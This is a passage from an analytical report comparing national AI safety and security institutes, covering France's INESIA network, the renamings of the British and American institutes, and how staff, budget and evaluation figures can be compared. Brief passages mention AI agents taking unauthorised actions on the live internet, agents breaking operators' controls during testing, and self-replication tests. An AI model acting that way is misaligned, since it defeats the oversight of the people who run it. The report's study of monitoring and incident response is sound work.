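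A second method is to count everyone who works for the four members. That gives several thousand people, but most of them do not work on AI safety. They include LNE engineers who test household products and Inria mathematicians who have never evaluated a model.

The most sensible method is to count only the members' staff who evaluate AI systems, but there is no public total for them either. The choice of method greatly affects the result. In an invented example, INESIA has 4 coordinators, and its members have 4,000 employees, of whom 80 evaluate AI. Compared with a British team of 100, France would have one twenty-fifth as many people if only the coordinators were counted, forty times as many if all the members' employees were counted, and four-fifths as many if only the evaluators were counted.

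Even the figure of 80 would need adjusting. If those people spent two of their five working days on AI evaluation, they would amount to 32 full-time staff. If only ten of them had agreed to take assignments from INESIA, ten would be the right number for judging how France might respond to an urgent request.

Counting tests has the same problem as counting people. LNE says it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems and has specialised in the field for over 15 years. It gave this figure ten days after INESIA's launch, so nearly all of the evaluations were done before the institute existed. Crediting them to INESIA would suggest that it had done about 50 times as much testing as Britain's institute, which has tested more than 30 advanced models.

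LNE's evaluations also differ in kind from tests of frontier models. They cover language processing, image processing and robotics, and many of them must predate today's general-purpose models. Testing how accurately a program recognises faces is a different job from spending five months building a simulated company for a model to attack. LNE's total is therefore poor evidence of how many frontier models France can test, though it is good evidence of long experience in measurement, which INESIA can draw on.

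The closure test used for the US centre gives a clearer answer for INESIA. If INESIA closed, LNE would keep testing, Inria would keep its €13.5 million programme and ANSSI would still publish advice on cyber risks. France would lose the common strategy, its single point of contact for foreign institutes and any joint project that no member would have started alone. These make up INESIA's own capacity, while the members' skills count towards France's capacity as a whole.

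### The case for a network

A government can set up a network quickly because it doesn't have to pass a law, find a building or recruit staff. INESIA could start with experienced people on its first day, but its speed owed a lot to earlier cooperation. Inria had been working with the other three members on these topics for more than a year before the launch, and its agreements with each of them were several years old. A country whose agencies had never worked together could announce a network just as fast but would probably wait much longer for results.

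Networks also bring together skills that one small institute would struggle to hire. AI evaluation needs experts in attacking computer systems and experts in measurement, and ANSSI and LNE had spent years training such people for other purposes. An institute that recruited its own team would have to compete with AI companies for them or take them from the agencies where they already worked.

Networks avoid only some duplication. France avoided building a second testing laboratory beside LNE, but a network cannot stop bodies outside it from covering the same subjects as its members. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, the French government's advisory council on AI, published *IA et cybersécurité* (2026), a short note on what such models mean for computer security. ANSSI advises on the same subject. Some overlap is useful, since an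 adviser and a cybersecurity agency may notice different things.

### The case against

The main objection is that no one is clearly answerable for the results. If INESIA missed a dangerous flaw in a model, parliament could question the two offices that steer it or the heads of its four members, and each could blame another. At the British institute, the chief executive is responsible for the testing team.

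The steering offices also have more control over some of the bodies they coordinate than over others. ANSSI is part of the SGDSN, so the SGDSN can give it instructions. PEReN is in the same ministry as the DGE. Inria and LNE have their own management, so the steering offices probably have to persuade them.

Members may also put their own priorities first. ANSSI's specialists are most useful to INESIA when a new model makes cyberattacks easier, which is also when ANSSI needs them most. In late 2026, for instance, ANSSI issued an opinion under its own name on what recent AI advances mean for cryptography. This work was important and clearly within ANSSI's remit, but the people who did it could not have been testing a model for INESIA at the same time, and INESIA's leaders could not have hired substitutes.

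There is little direct evidence that either problem has caused harm in France, partly because INESIA publishes so little about how it divides its work. Japan's institute has made this complaint about its own many layers of governance, which gives the objection some support.

Written commitments would reduce both problems. Each member could promise a fixed number of staff days a year, name the people who would provide them, and agree on who may assign those people in an emergency. India's cells come close to this on paper. The promised days would also give outsiders a figure to compare with the staff of an ordinary institute, provided the members delivered them.

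A government could instead replace the network with a single body. The French think tank Institut Montaigne suggested this before INESIA existed, in *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*. The paper proposed that France start with an evaluation centre in 2024 and then create an AI authority, mainly to assess the performance and risks of the most advanced systems. Such an authority would have had one head, one budget and a staff that was easy to count. It would also have needed years to build up the experience that LNE and ANSSI already had, unless it took their staff.

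## How did the turn toward security since 2025 change the institutes?

Between February 2025 and autumn 2026, the British and American institutes and the International Network dropped the word "safety" from their names, and Germany decided to found a security institute. The British institute's work changed less than its name did. The US centre changed more than the British institute: it began tracking Chinese AI, lost two directors in 2026 and stopped publishing at least some of its test results.

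### The new names and the official reasons

| Date | Body | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2025 | UK institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | US centre | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| December 2025 | International Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
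| June 2026 | Germany's institute | None (new body) | AI Security Institute |
| Autumn 2026 | US centre | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* explains that the name reflects a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also had an economic reason, hoping that a security institute would raise public confidence in AI and so speed up its adoption.

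The United States gave almost the opposite reason. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. Yet the same statement made national security the main subject of the centre's tests, even though the centre's new name did not include the word "security".

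The International Network's members confirmed a new name at a meeting in San Diego, and MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported the change. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology, but does not explain why "safety" was dropped. By then neither the British nor the American member had "safety" in its own name. The members could also agree on measurement without agreeing on which risks matter most. In February 2026 NIST announced that the American centre would use the network to advocate both American interests and high-quality measurement.

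The second American renaming followed a government-wide change of terminology and had little to do with the centre itself. On 29 September 2026, President Trump said that the government would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence" because "artificial" did not describe the technology accurately, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) reports that the whole federal government adopted the term, although some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate. The centre's mandate stayed almost word for word the same. On NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, "SI" replaces "AI", and a reference to "NIST staff" replaces the name of a NIST laboratory.

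### Germany's dispute over scope

In June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to create the country's institute. According to Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, the idea had gained wider attention during a public debate about whether attackers could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos against the German financial system. The institute was therefore linked to security from the start, but Germans still disagree about what it should study.

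Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants it to focus on the threats that the most advanced models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, want a wider remit that also takes in ethical questions, data protection, people's control over AI systems, and the ways in which employers, health services, the police and other public bodies use AI.

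If a hospital uses a model to decide which patients to treat first, the institute under Bitkom's plan might study whether attackers could use the model to break into the hospital's network. Under DFKI's plan, it might also study whether the model ranks older patients too low, since waiting too long harms patients whether or not it is classed as a security problem. That second question needs doctors and lawyers as well as computer scientists, so an institute with a fixed budget would have fewer people left to test for cyberattacks.

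Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing to host the institute. Wählisch thinks the choice of city matters much less than what happens after the institute finds a serious risk. The government has not decided which authority could then demand a correction, or when the institute should tell the public.

### What changed in Britain's work

Britain launched its institute in 2023 with the stated goal of exploring all the risks of AI, from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control, according to eWeek. The 2025 announcement excluded bias and freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons technology committee that other parts of the department would deal with those subjects, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination.

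This kept work on bias within the department, but a programme that helps people build fairer systems is not an exact replacement for government testers who measure bias in an unreleased model.

The institute continued to study loss of control. Kyle wrote in the same letter that future risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, and that Britain must not ignore this. The institute's later work supports his account. It was still measuring self-replication skills in 2025 and later funded alignment research through the Alignment Project, both of which many researchers would call safety work.

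The institute also gained some tasks. A new criminal misuse team began working with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on subjects such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. It has since tested leading open-weight models from China.

The UK institute's security partners include the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre. Kyle described the institute as continuing to work with them, so the renaming mostly deepened existing relationships. The institute still publishes detailed test results, and in 2026 it published an account of unauthorised actions its own agents took on the live internet.

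### What changed in the American work

Lutnick's 2025 mandate replaced the centre's broad original goals with more specific ones. It made the centre the government's main point of contact for industry on testing and gave it six tasks, four of which involve evaluations. The centre had to lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also had to assess foreign AI systems, look for backdoors in them and track the international competition in AI. Another task, protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation, is closer to trade diplomacy than to measurement.

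By March 2026, the centre had five focus areas, according to a presentation to an advisory committee (NIST, 2026): adopting AI in the American economy, promoting the adoption of American AI abroad, competing with China, deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. "Security" therefore covers different subjects in the two countries. The British institute is mainly concerned with the harm that models could do, while the American centre is also concerned with keeping the United States ahead.

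The centre's published work partly changed after its renaming in 2025. Before then, according to NIST, it had tested a model with the British institute ahead of the model's release and drafted guidelines on misuse. It has since evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. But NIST also lists more joint work with the British institute in 2026, and an agreement to support evaluations of AI that federal agencies might buy.

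The centre's access to American models also widened in May 2026, when it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Such agreements matter more to a testing body than its name does. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach.

Some of the centre's newest work would have suited a safety institute. In October 2026 it issued ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) uses cybersecurity terms to address loss of control, in which AI agents break an operator's controls during training or testing without being told to. The practices include monitoring the agents, keeping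 evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government.

### Leadership, publication and the bill in Congress

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* linked the removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) reports that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months.

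The centre still had no permanent director when the Associated Press reported on it on 8 November, in a story published by ABC News, and the head of NIST was also serving as acting director. Two former officials told the news agency that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. An informal arrangement would also leave few public documents to check their account against.

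The account also says the centre has stopped publishing its research. The halt seems to have begun in June, when administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, questioned the decision that same month in a letter to two White House officials, according to Senator Budd's office (2026). In the full letter, Budd argued that the centre's public reports had compared leading Chinese models with American ones and revealed serious security weaknesses. The pause therefore worked against one of the administration's aims for the centre.

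The halt was narrower than the Associated Press account suggests. New reports on American models seem to have stopped, but the centre has evidently kept publishing guidance and at least one report on a Chinese model. Its web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out on 16 June, a week after the first reports of the pause. The October practices followed, and on 24 November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", the extra help a model gives its user. Comments on the draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), are due by February.

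The executive order behind the pause, dated 2 June, told federal agencies to develop cybersecurity standards and ways of evaluating advanced AI, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The government finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it a month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

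Congress could give the centre a firmer legal basis. On 25 June the House science committee voted unanimously for Jay Obernolte's bill to establish it in law and name it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year and cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Roll Call reported that Obernolte proposed removing the cap, then withdrew the proposal because the right number was not yet clear.

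A law would make it harder for a president to close the centre or replace its mandate. It would not bring back the missing reports unless it also required the centre to publish them. The centre could still lose directors and experienced staff.

### Was it more than a change of wording?

Some good evidence from Britain suggests that the change was mostly wording. In a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected priorities that the team had "always focused on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had focused on security from the start. Ministers and chairs have a reason to stress continuity, but the institute's later tests support their claims. Some people read the first American renaming the same way. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an announcement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie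 welcomed it as a continuation of the institute's core mission.

Carvao (2025), at Harvard, disagreed and saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competitiveness. The mandate and the March 2026 focus areas support this reading for the United States, although the guidance on AI agents shows that the centre did not abandon long-term risk. In Britain, the clearest loss is the work on bias and some wider effects on society. The size of that loss depends on how much of this work the institute had been doing, and a broad founding goal doesn't prove that many of its staff worked on these topics.

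On a more hopeful reading, closeness to powerful officials brings influence and money. Security agencies can give an institute secret information about threats and act on what it finds, as the National Cyber Security Centre did after the Zero Energy test. Some people told the Associated Press that working closer to President Trump could give the US centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry.

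An institute could both gain the White House's attention and lose the freedom to publish what the White House dislikes. So far there is better evidence that the second has happened. The centre's $10 million allocation is still small, and the larger sum in Obernolte's bill is only a proposal. The NSA's name on the October practices may persuade more companies to read them, but it doesn't show that the centre has more influence over government decisions.

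### Three problems for comparison

When an institute keeps some of its work secret, outsiders can't reliably judge how much it does by counting its publications. Suppose an institute tests 20 models and publishes 15 reports one year, then tests 30 models and publishes five reports the next. Its published output has fallen by two-thirds even though its testing has grown by half. The published reports may also be unrepresentative. If the US centre publishes assessments of Chinese models but withholds those of American ones, a reader could wrongly conclude that it rarely tests American models.

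An institute could reduce this problem by publishing how many models it tested and for which risks, even if it kept the findings secret. The British figure of more than 30 models is useful in this way. It provides little information about the quality of the tests, which a legislative committee or auditor with security clearance would have to check. Where no figure exists, anyone comparing institutes should record "unknown" rather than zero.

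A change of remit makes it harder to compare an institute with its own past. If an institute had 80 testers working on security and 20 on bias, and a minister moved everyone to security, total staff would stay the same, but the security team would grow by a quarter and the bias team would disappear. A fall in publications about bias would then reflect the new instructions rather than weaker staff. Following one subject over time, such as the British self-replication tests, is safer than comparing totals from before and after the change. Any bias work that moved to another part of the government should still count toward the country's overall capacity.

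Testing can also move to agencies whose budgets are secret. The June 2026 order gave tasks to the Treasury secretary and the director of the NSA, and the NSA now has its own Super Intelligence Security Center. The US centre's mandate covers only "unclassified" evaluations, so another agency must lead any classified ones. Reuters has reported that some of the US centre's officials would move to the White House.

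If 20 of the 34 American evaluation staff counted by a Korean newspaper moved to the NSA, the centre would appear to lose more than half its testing team. The United States would still have the same 34 people, possibly with better access to intelligence. There is no public evidence that a move on this scale has happened, but outsiders might not notice if it did. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the new process remained confidential.

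Britain has a milder version of the problem. The National Cyber Security Centre, which helped with Zero Energy, belongs to the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the government does not publish a separate budget for GCHQ's AI work. Published figures will therefore tend to favour countries that do most of their testing in an open, civilian institute.

### A new type or a new subject?

Security is better treated as a subject than as a fifth type of institute, because institutes of any type can work on it, whether by testing models for cyberattacks, writing guidance on containing AI agents, funding research on biological weapons or coordinating the agencies that deal with them. The British institute was an in-house evaluator before February 2025 and still is.

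A single "security" category would group the open British institute with a secret military laboratory and hide their difference in openness, which matters most for comparison. A separate type is still reasonable to consider, because security work needs cleared staff and protected buildings, and its main readers may be intelligence officers rather than companies or the public. An institute that worked only for such readers would share almost nothing with today's British institute except its tests. But a civilian evaluator may also need clearance for some of its work, and a security institute may publish a great deal.

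The table can instead list subject and openness in separate columns from type, as it already does with regulatory power. It would then describe the British institute as an evaluator that works mainly on security and publishes many of its results. The American institute would be an evaluator that also writes standards, works on national security and competition with China, and publishes its guidance more readily than its tests of American models. Germany's openness column would be blank, and its subject would be provisional until the government chooses between the remits that Bitkom and the DFKI researchers want.

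## Do staff, budget and output figures mean the same thing in every type?

Mostly they don't. Narrower definitions make some of these figures comparable across the four types, but others have no common meaning.

### Measurement equivalence

An indicator is equivalent across groups if it relates to the underlying quality in the same way in each. Education researchers need equivalent indicators to compare pupils in different countries. A mathematics test full of long word problems measures mathematical ability in fluent readers, but it partly measures reading in pupils who are still learning the language. Two pupils with the same score may therefore differ in mathematical ability.

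For institutes, a simple equation expresses the idea:

indicator = a + b × capacity + error

Here a is the indicator's value in an institute with no capacity, and b is how much the indicator rises with each extra unit of capacity. The error covers everything else, such as a vacancy in the week of the count. If a and b are the same in every type, the indicator is fully comparable. If only b is the same, changes in the indicator can be compared across types, but not its totals.

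Suppose capacity means the number of thorough model tests an institute can run in a year. If an evaluator needs four people to run its office and two more for each test, a staff of ten can run three tests. Suppose also that a coordination network's secretariat needs ten people to organise its members, whether those members run no tests or twenty. Four more staff would let the evaluator run two more tests a year, but adding them to the secretariat would not increase the number of tests.

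Statisticians can estimate a and b when they have data on hundreds of cases. There are only about a dozen institutes, spread over four types, so anyone comparing them has to judge from how each one works whether its a and b are likely to match the others'.

### Total staff and technical staff

The number of technical staff is a fair sign of how much testing an evaluator can do. DSIT's count of over 100 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute excludes the policy, operations and strategy teams, which the institute lists separately.

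The Korean newspaper 이데일리 reported 200 evaluation staff at the British institute and 34 at the American one, a ratio of about six to one. Japan's government gives 200 as the British institute's whole staff, so the newspaper may have compared everyone at one institute with only the testers at the other. Counting only the 100 British technical staff lowers the ratio to about three, close to the "more than three times" that Transformer reported in July 2026.

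Even the figure of 200 is hard to reconcile with the other figures. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that bodies like the British institute have six to ten technical employees for each support employee. On that basis, a staff of 200 would include over 170 technical people. Either DSIT's figure of "over 100" technical staff is a low estimate, or the two sources define technical work differently.

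The American staff figure depends on whether it covers only the centre or all AI work at its host body, NIST. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 93 positions for all of the agency's AI work in fiscal 2026, which ended in September 2026. They amount to 82 full-time equivalents, a unit in which two half-time employees count as one. Compared with these 82, Britain's 100 technical staff no longer look like a large lead. But a NIST presentation showed that the agency divides its AI work between the centre and its Information Technology Laboratory, and many of the 82 probably write guidelines or build benchmarks rather than test the newest models.

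NIST's request for 34 new posts at the centre could accurately be reported as 5, 25, 29 or 34 people, depending on the definition of technical staff and on whether posts or full-time equivalents are counted. Five of the 34 posts have the title of evaluations scientist. Another 24 have other technical titles, including two specialists in attacking computer systems, a standards architect and three IT specialists. The last five are for managers, analysts and administrative support. NIST counts the 34 posts as 25 full-time equivalents in the first year because recruits would arrive during the year.

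The Korean newspaper's 34 Americans may be these same 34 posts, in which case it counted people the centre hoped to hire. The match may equally be a coincidence.

Staff figures have a different meaning in the other types. A standards body needs committee secretaries and drafters as much as engineers, so counting only its technical staff would understate what it can do. In research-funding programmes and networks, most of the specialists work for other organisations.

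### The American and British budgets

In a report that ABC News published in November 2026, the Associated Press put the US centre's $10 million a year at one-eighth of the British figure. The British figure probably comes from a table of research budgets in which DSIT (2025) plans £60 million a year for the UK institute from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26. At about $1.33 to the pound, £60 million is $80 million, which is eight times the US figure.

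The £60 million is a research and development budget, and DSIT does not divide it into staff, computing and grants. It probably covers at least some of the institute's grants to outside researchers, such as the £5 million programme described in SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. DSIT also treats its figures as a guide, because it may move money between years.

The American $10 million is a narrower sum. According to Federal Budget IQ, which follows US government spending, the text accompanying the 2026 budget directs NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million is for the centre. Most accounts, including a coalition letter to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), give both figures without these qualifications. NIST puts the centre's base budget at $11 million.

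The $10 million also leaves out a separate $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, which the centre received from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The Institute for Progress counts half of the loan in each year, which brings its total for 2026 to $15 million. The even split is approximate. NIST recorded a $4.3 million transfer for "IT modernization" in 2025, which was probably part of this loan.

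Staff lent to the centre free of charge by other agencies are also missing, because their salaries stay in those agencies' budgets. The AI work in the rest of NIST is missing too. The table shows the ratio recalculated under five definitions, at the same exchange rate.

| What the figures include | United States | United Kingdom | British sum as a multiple of the American |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's own budget, 2026/27 for Britain | $10 million | $80 million | 8 |
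| The same plus the loan, 2025/26 for Britain | $15 million | $88 million | 5.9 |
| NIST's request for the centre for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | $80 million | 3 |
| All of NIST's AI work, but only the institute in Britain | $56 million | $80 million | 1.4 |
| The measurement laboratories of both countries | $844 million | $254 million | 0.3 |

The ratio of 5.9 explains why Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the British institute had almost six times the centre's funding. Four months later, the Associated Press wrote that the institute had eight times as much. The loan covered the budget year that ended on 30 September, between the two articles, so both ratios can be right for their own dates, although readers couldn't tell this from the headline figures.

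The next two rows narrow the gap for different reasons. The $27 million is what NIST requested, and Congress does not have to approve it. *NIST Budget Update*, a set of June slides by Gates and Szakal (2026), gave $28 million for the same plan. Gates and Szakal probably measured the increase from the amount Congress had approved, whereas the formal request used a base already adjusted for inflation. The $56 million for all of NIST's AI work is actual funding, but the British column leaves out AI work at Britain's own measurement laboratories and standards bodies, so the two figures don't cover the same range of work.

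Counting the laboratories on both sides reverses the order and puts the United States ahead. Gates and Szakal give $843.9 million for NIST's laboratory programmes in fiscal 2026. Britain funds its measurement laboratories mainly through the National Measurement System, for which DSIT plans £131 million in 2026/27. Adding the institute's £60 million makes £191 million. This row does not measure AI capacity, since NIST's sum also pays for fire research and a neutron source, but it shows how much including a host body can change the comparison.

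The best guides to Britain's advantage in money that could pay for tests are the ratios of 5.9 for 2025/26 and 8 for the year after. Both are probably too high, because some of the British money goes to outside researchers as grants. If that share were a quarter of the £60 million, for example, the institute would have about $60 million for its own work, and the ratio would fall from 8 to 6. The actual share is not public.

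### What a budget buys

Budgets are also a poor substitute for a missing staff figure, because staff costs are only part of spending. NIST planned to spend about $5.1 million of its requested $16 million increase on pay and benefits, and most of the rest on research contracts, other outside services, equipment and utilities. The Institute for Progress estimates the full cost of one technical employee at the US centre at about $350,000 a year, of which $195,200 is salary. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 29 people only if the centre spent nothing on anything else.

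The same estimates help check the disputed size of the American staff, which Japan's institute put at about 60 in March 2026. Sixty full-time employees would cost about $21 million a year at the think tank's cost per employee, or about $16 million at the lower average salary in NIST's request. The centre had $15 million or $16 million that year, including the loan, so the 60 probably included part-time staff or people paid by other bodies.

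The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on its institute to match Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget. That share is a reasonable measure of political priority but a poor one of capacity, because a simulated network for testing models costs about as much to build in a large country as in a small one.

### How the 2024 figures reorder countries

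The overview table that Araujo and colleagues published in October 2024 also lists each institute's funding. The figures are out of date, but they show how treating different kinds of funding as the same can mislead readers. The Centre for Future Generations, the main source for the figures, explained what several of them covered.

The sums are in different currencies, and Canada's 50 million is worth less than the EU's 46.5 million, although it is the second-largest figure before conversion. The table below shows the sums converted at rough exchange rates for autumn 2024 and expressed as annual amounts. The EU and Singapore had set-up money with no stated period, so the last two columns show their annual amounts if the money covered one year or five.

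| Body | Sum in the 2024 table | Total in US dollars | Per year, if set-up money lasts one year | Per year, if set-up money lasts five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £100 million until 2030 | $130 million | $19 million | $19 million |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million, set-up | $51 million | $51 million | $10 million |
| Singapore | $37 million, set-up in 2022 | $37 million | $37 million | $7 million |
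| Canada | C$50 million | $37 million | $7 million | $7 million |
| US centre | $10 million for 2024/25 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |

The budget ranking depends on whether totals or annual amounts are compared. The United States has the smallest total, but its annual amount is larger than Canada's because Canada's money had to last five years. The EU has the largest annual amount if its set-up money lasted one year, but is roughly level with the United States if it lasted five.

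An annual average is misleading if the total behind it is mislabelled. The British row spreads £100 million over the seven financial years to 2029/30, or about £14 million a year. But the Centre for Future Generations explained in its text that the £100 million was an initial investment, and that the government had separately promised to maintain the institute's 2024/25 funding until 2030. Its table merged the two into one entry. Britain gave the institute £66 million in 2025/26 alone, more than four times the £14 million average. With the correct figure, Britain would be first in every column.

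In late 2025, hey.paris made the same mistake when it described Australia's A$29.9 million as a fraction of Britain's £100 million. Australia's sum is smaller, but it is a commitment for an unstated period, while Britain's was a first investment. If the Australian money has to last four years, it comes to about A$7.5 million a year, and the fair comparison is with the £60 million Britain now plans to spend annually.

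### Current figures

More recent figures exist for six of the national institutes, but they are still a mix of targets, ceilings and multi-year sums, so the table gives the main caveat beside each figure.

| Institute | Staff | Money | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Over 100 technical, perhaps 200 in all | £60 million for 2026/27 | Probably includes grants to outside researchers |
| US | 34 evaluation staff by one newspaper's count | $10 million a year | A ceiling that leaves out NIST's other AI work |
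| Japan | 60, the target for fiscal 2026 | ¥8.8 billion in a supplementary budget | One-off money, part of which goes to another laboratory |
| Canada | Unknown | C$50 million over five years, and another C$50 million promised in 2026 | More than half of the first sum goes to CIFAR |
| South Korea | 6 evaluation staff | Unknown | Leaves out engineers borrowed from ETRI |
| Australia | Unknown | A$29.9 million | Probably covers several years |

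Only the British and American budgets are annual sums for institutes that mainly test models. Japan's budget is large for one year because the government is rebuilding its institute, so treating it as a normal annual budget would greatly overstate what the institute's present staff can deliver.

### Computing power

An evaluator's computing power limits how many tests it can run and how long they can be, and the UK institute has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

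However, computing need not take much of the budget. The Institute for Progress, in its plan for a fully equipped US centre, puts computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or roughly $6 million of the $84 million total. The plan assumes that a set of tests can run for many years before it needs major updates. British experience with cyber ranges suggests that this is optimistic, so such an institute might need more money for building tests as well as running them.

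In the other types, the same figure has little to do with testing. Writing guidance requires hardly any computing. A funder usually gives its computing power to the researchers it supports. The Alignment Project, for example, offered them up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the technology news site DIGIT. A network's computers belong to its members. Even for comparing two evaluators, the number of chips each owns is a weak measure, because either could rent more. The number of hours of computing that testers can use when a new model arrives would be a more useful measure.

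### Evaluations and publications

Counts of evaluations lack a common unit. The British institute's figure of more than 30 is the number of models evaluated. Its Inspect software comes with over 100 ready-made evaluations, as hey.paris notes, but these are packages of tasks. The 1,500 evaluations by the French laboratory LNE are mostly separate jobs on many kinds of AI system. The Zero Energy results could count as one test, three models or more than 23 runs.

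In its budget request, NIST gives one performance measure for the US centre's expansion, the number of published testing and evaluation reports on frontier models. With the extra money, the centre would publish eight reports in 2027 rather than four, and 12 a year from 2029 rather than five.

The centre kept testing models after the June 2026 pause in such reports, according to two people who spoke to Transformer. If the pause continues, the centre will appear to be failing by this measure even if it does all the testing that NIST planned. The measure also makes the extra reports look expensive, because a $16 million increase for four more reports in 2027 is $4 million per report. But $11 million of the increase is for rapid testing, which produces findings whether or not anyone publishes them.

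A more informative measure is the number of vulnerabilities that developers credit each institute with finding, in the documents they publish with their models. Transformer found that OpenAI (for GPT-5.6) and Anthropic (for Mythos and Fable) credited the British institute with several and the American centre with none. Developers have little reason to admit faults in their own products just to flatter an institute, but they choose which findings to mention, and the centre may have reported some privately. The count also excludes work such as writing standards, so an institute that specialises in that would score zero however well it did its job.

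Publications are a standards body's main product, but they are a poorer guide to the output of the other types. Evaluators keep some results secret, funded research takes years to appear, and a network's members publish under their own names.

### Use of an institute's methods by others

Adoption by outsiders is better evidence of quality than the number of documents an institute has issued, and it is relevant to every type of institute. Other evaluators can use an institute's software, companies can follow its guidance, testers can apply a method its grantees developed, and members of a network can agree to work in the same way.

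Adoption is still difficult to count. A download doesn't show that anyone ran the software, and a company can announce that it follows a guide without changing its tests. Providers also have legal reasons to follow the EU's code of practice, so the number of signatories partly reflects legal pressure. Counting the organisations that changed a test or safeguard because of the institute's work would be fairer, but it would require asking them.

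Widespread use also develops slowly and is a poor measure of an institute's current staff. If the whole British team resigned tomorrow, people around the world would keep using Inspect.

### The indicators by type

| Indicator | In-house evaluator | Standards and measurement body | Research-funding programme | Coordination network | Comparable across types? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff | Testers and their support | Drafters, secretaries and engineers | People who manage grants | Secretariat only | No |
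| Technical staff | Close to testing capacity | People who can design methods | Few, as researchers work elsewhere | Mostly members' employees | Yes, if limited to people the institute can assign |
| Annual budget | Tests, computing and some grants | Staff, meetings and contractors | Mostly money passed on | Leaves out members' spending | Partly, once grants are separate |
| Computing power | Limits the number and length of tests | Little needed | Mostly for grantees | Belongs to members | Only for testing |
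| Number of evaluations | Main output, but of uneven depth | Trials of new methods | Grantees' experiments | Members' tests | Only for tests of the same kind |
| Publications | The part it may disclose | Main product | Results of earlier grants | Mostly members' work | No |
| Use by others | Shared tests and software | Adoption of guidance | Use of grantees' methods | Use of joint methods | Yes, as a sign of influence |

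Technical staff figures can be compared across types if they count only full-time-equivalent specialists whom the institute can assign to a test at short notice. An evaluator would count its own testers, a network would count the people its members have promised, and a funder would count any researchers under contract to help. One more person adds about the same testing capacity in each type, so b is roughly equal across types, and a is close to zero because the count leaves out support staff. A standards body might have a low figure and still be excellent, since the figure measures only testing capacity.

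Annual spending on an institute's own work is the next best choice. It has a common unit, and excluding grants removes the largest difference between a funder and an evaluator. However, an hour of drafting and an hour of testing still count the same if they cost the same, and pay differs between countries. Total staff and publications cannot be compared across types, because no adjustment would make a secretariat's employees equivalent to testers or a grantee's paper equivalent to a technical standard.

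### What published indices count

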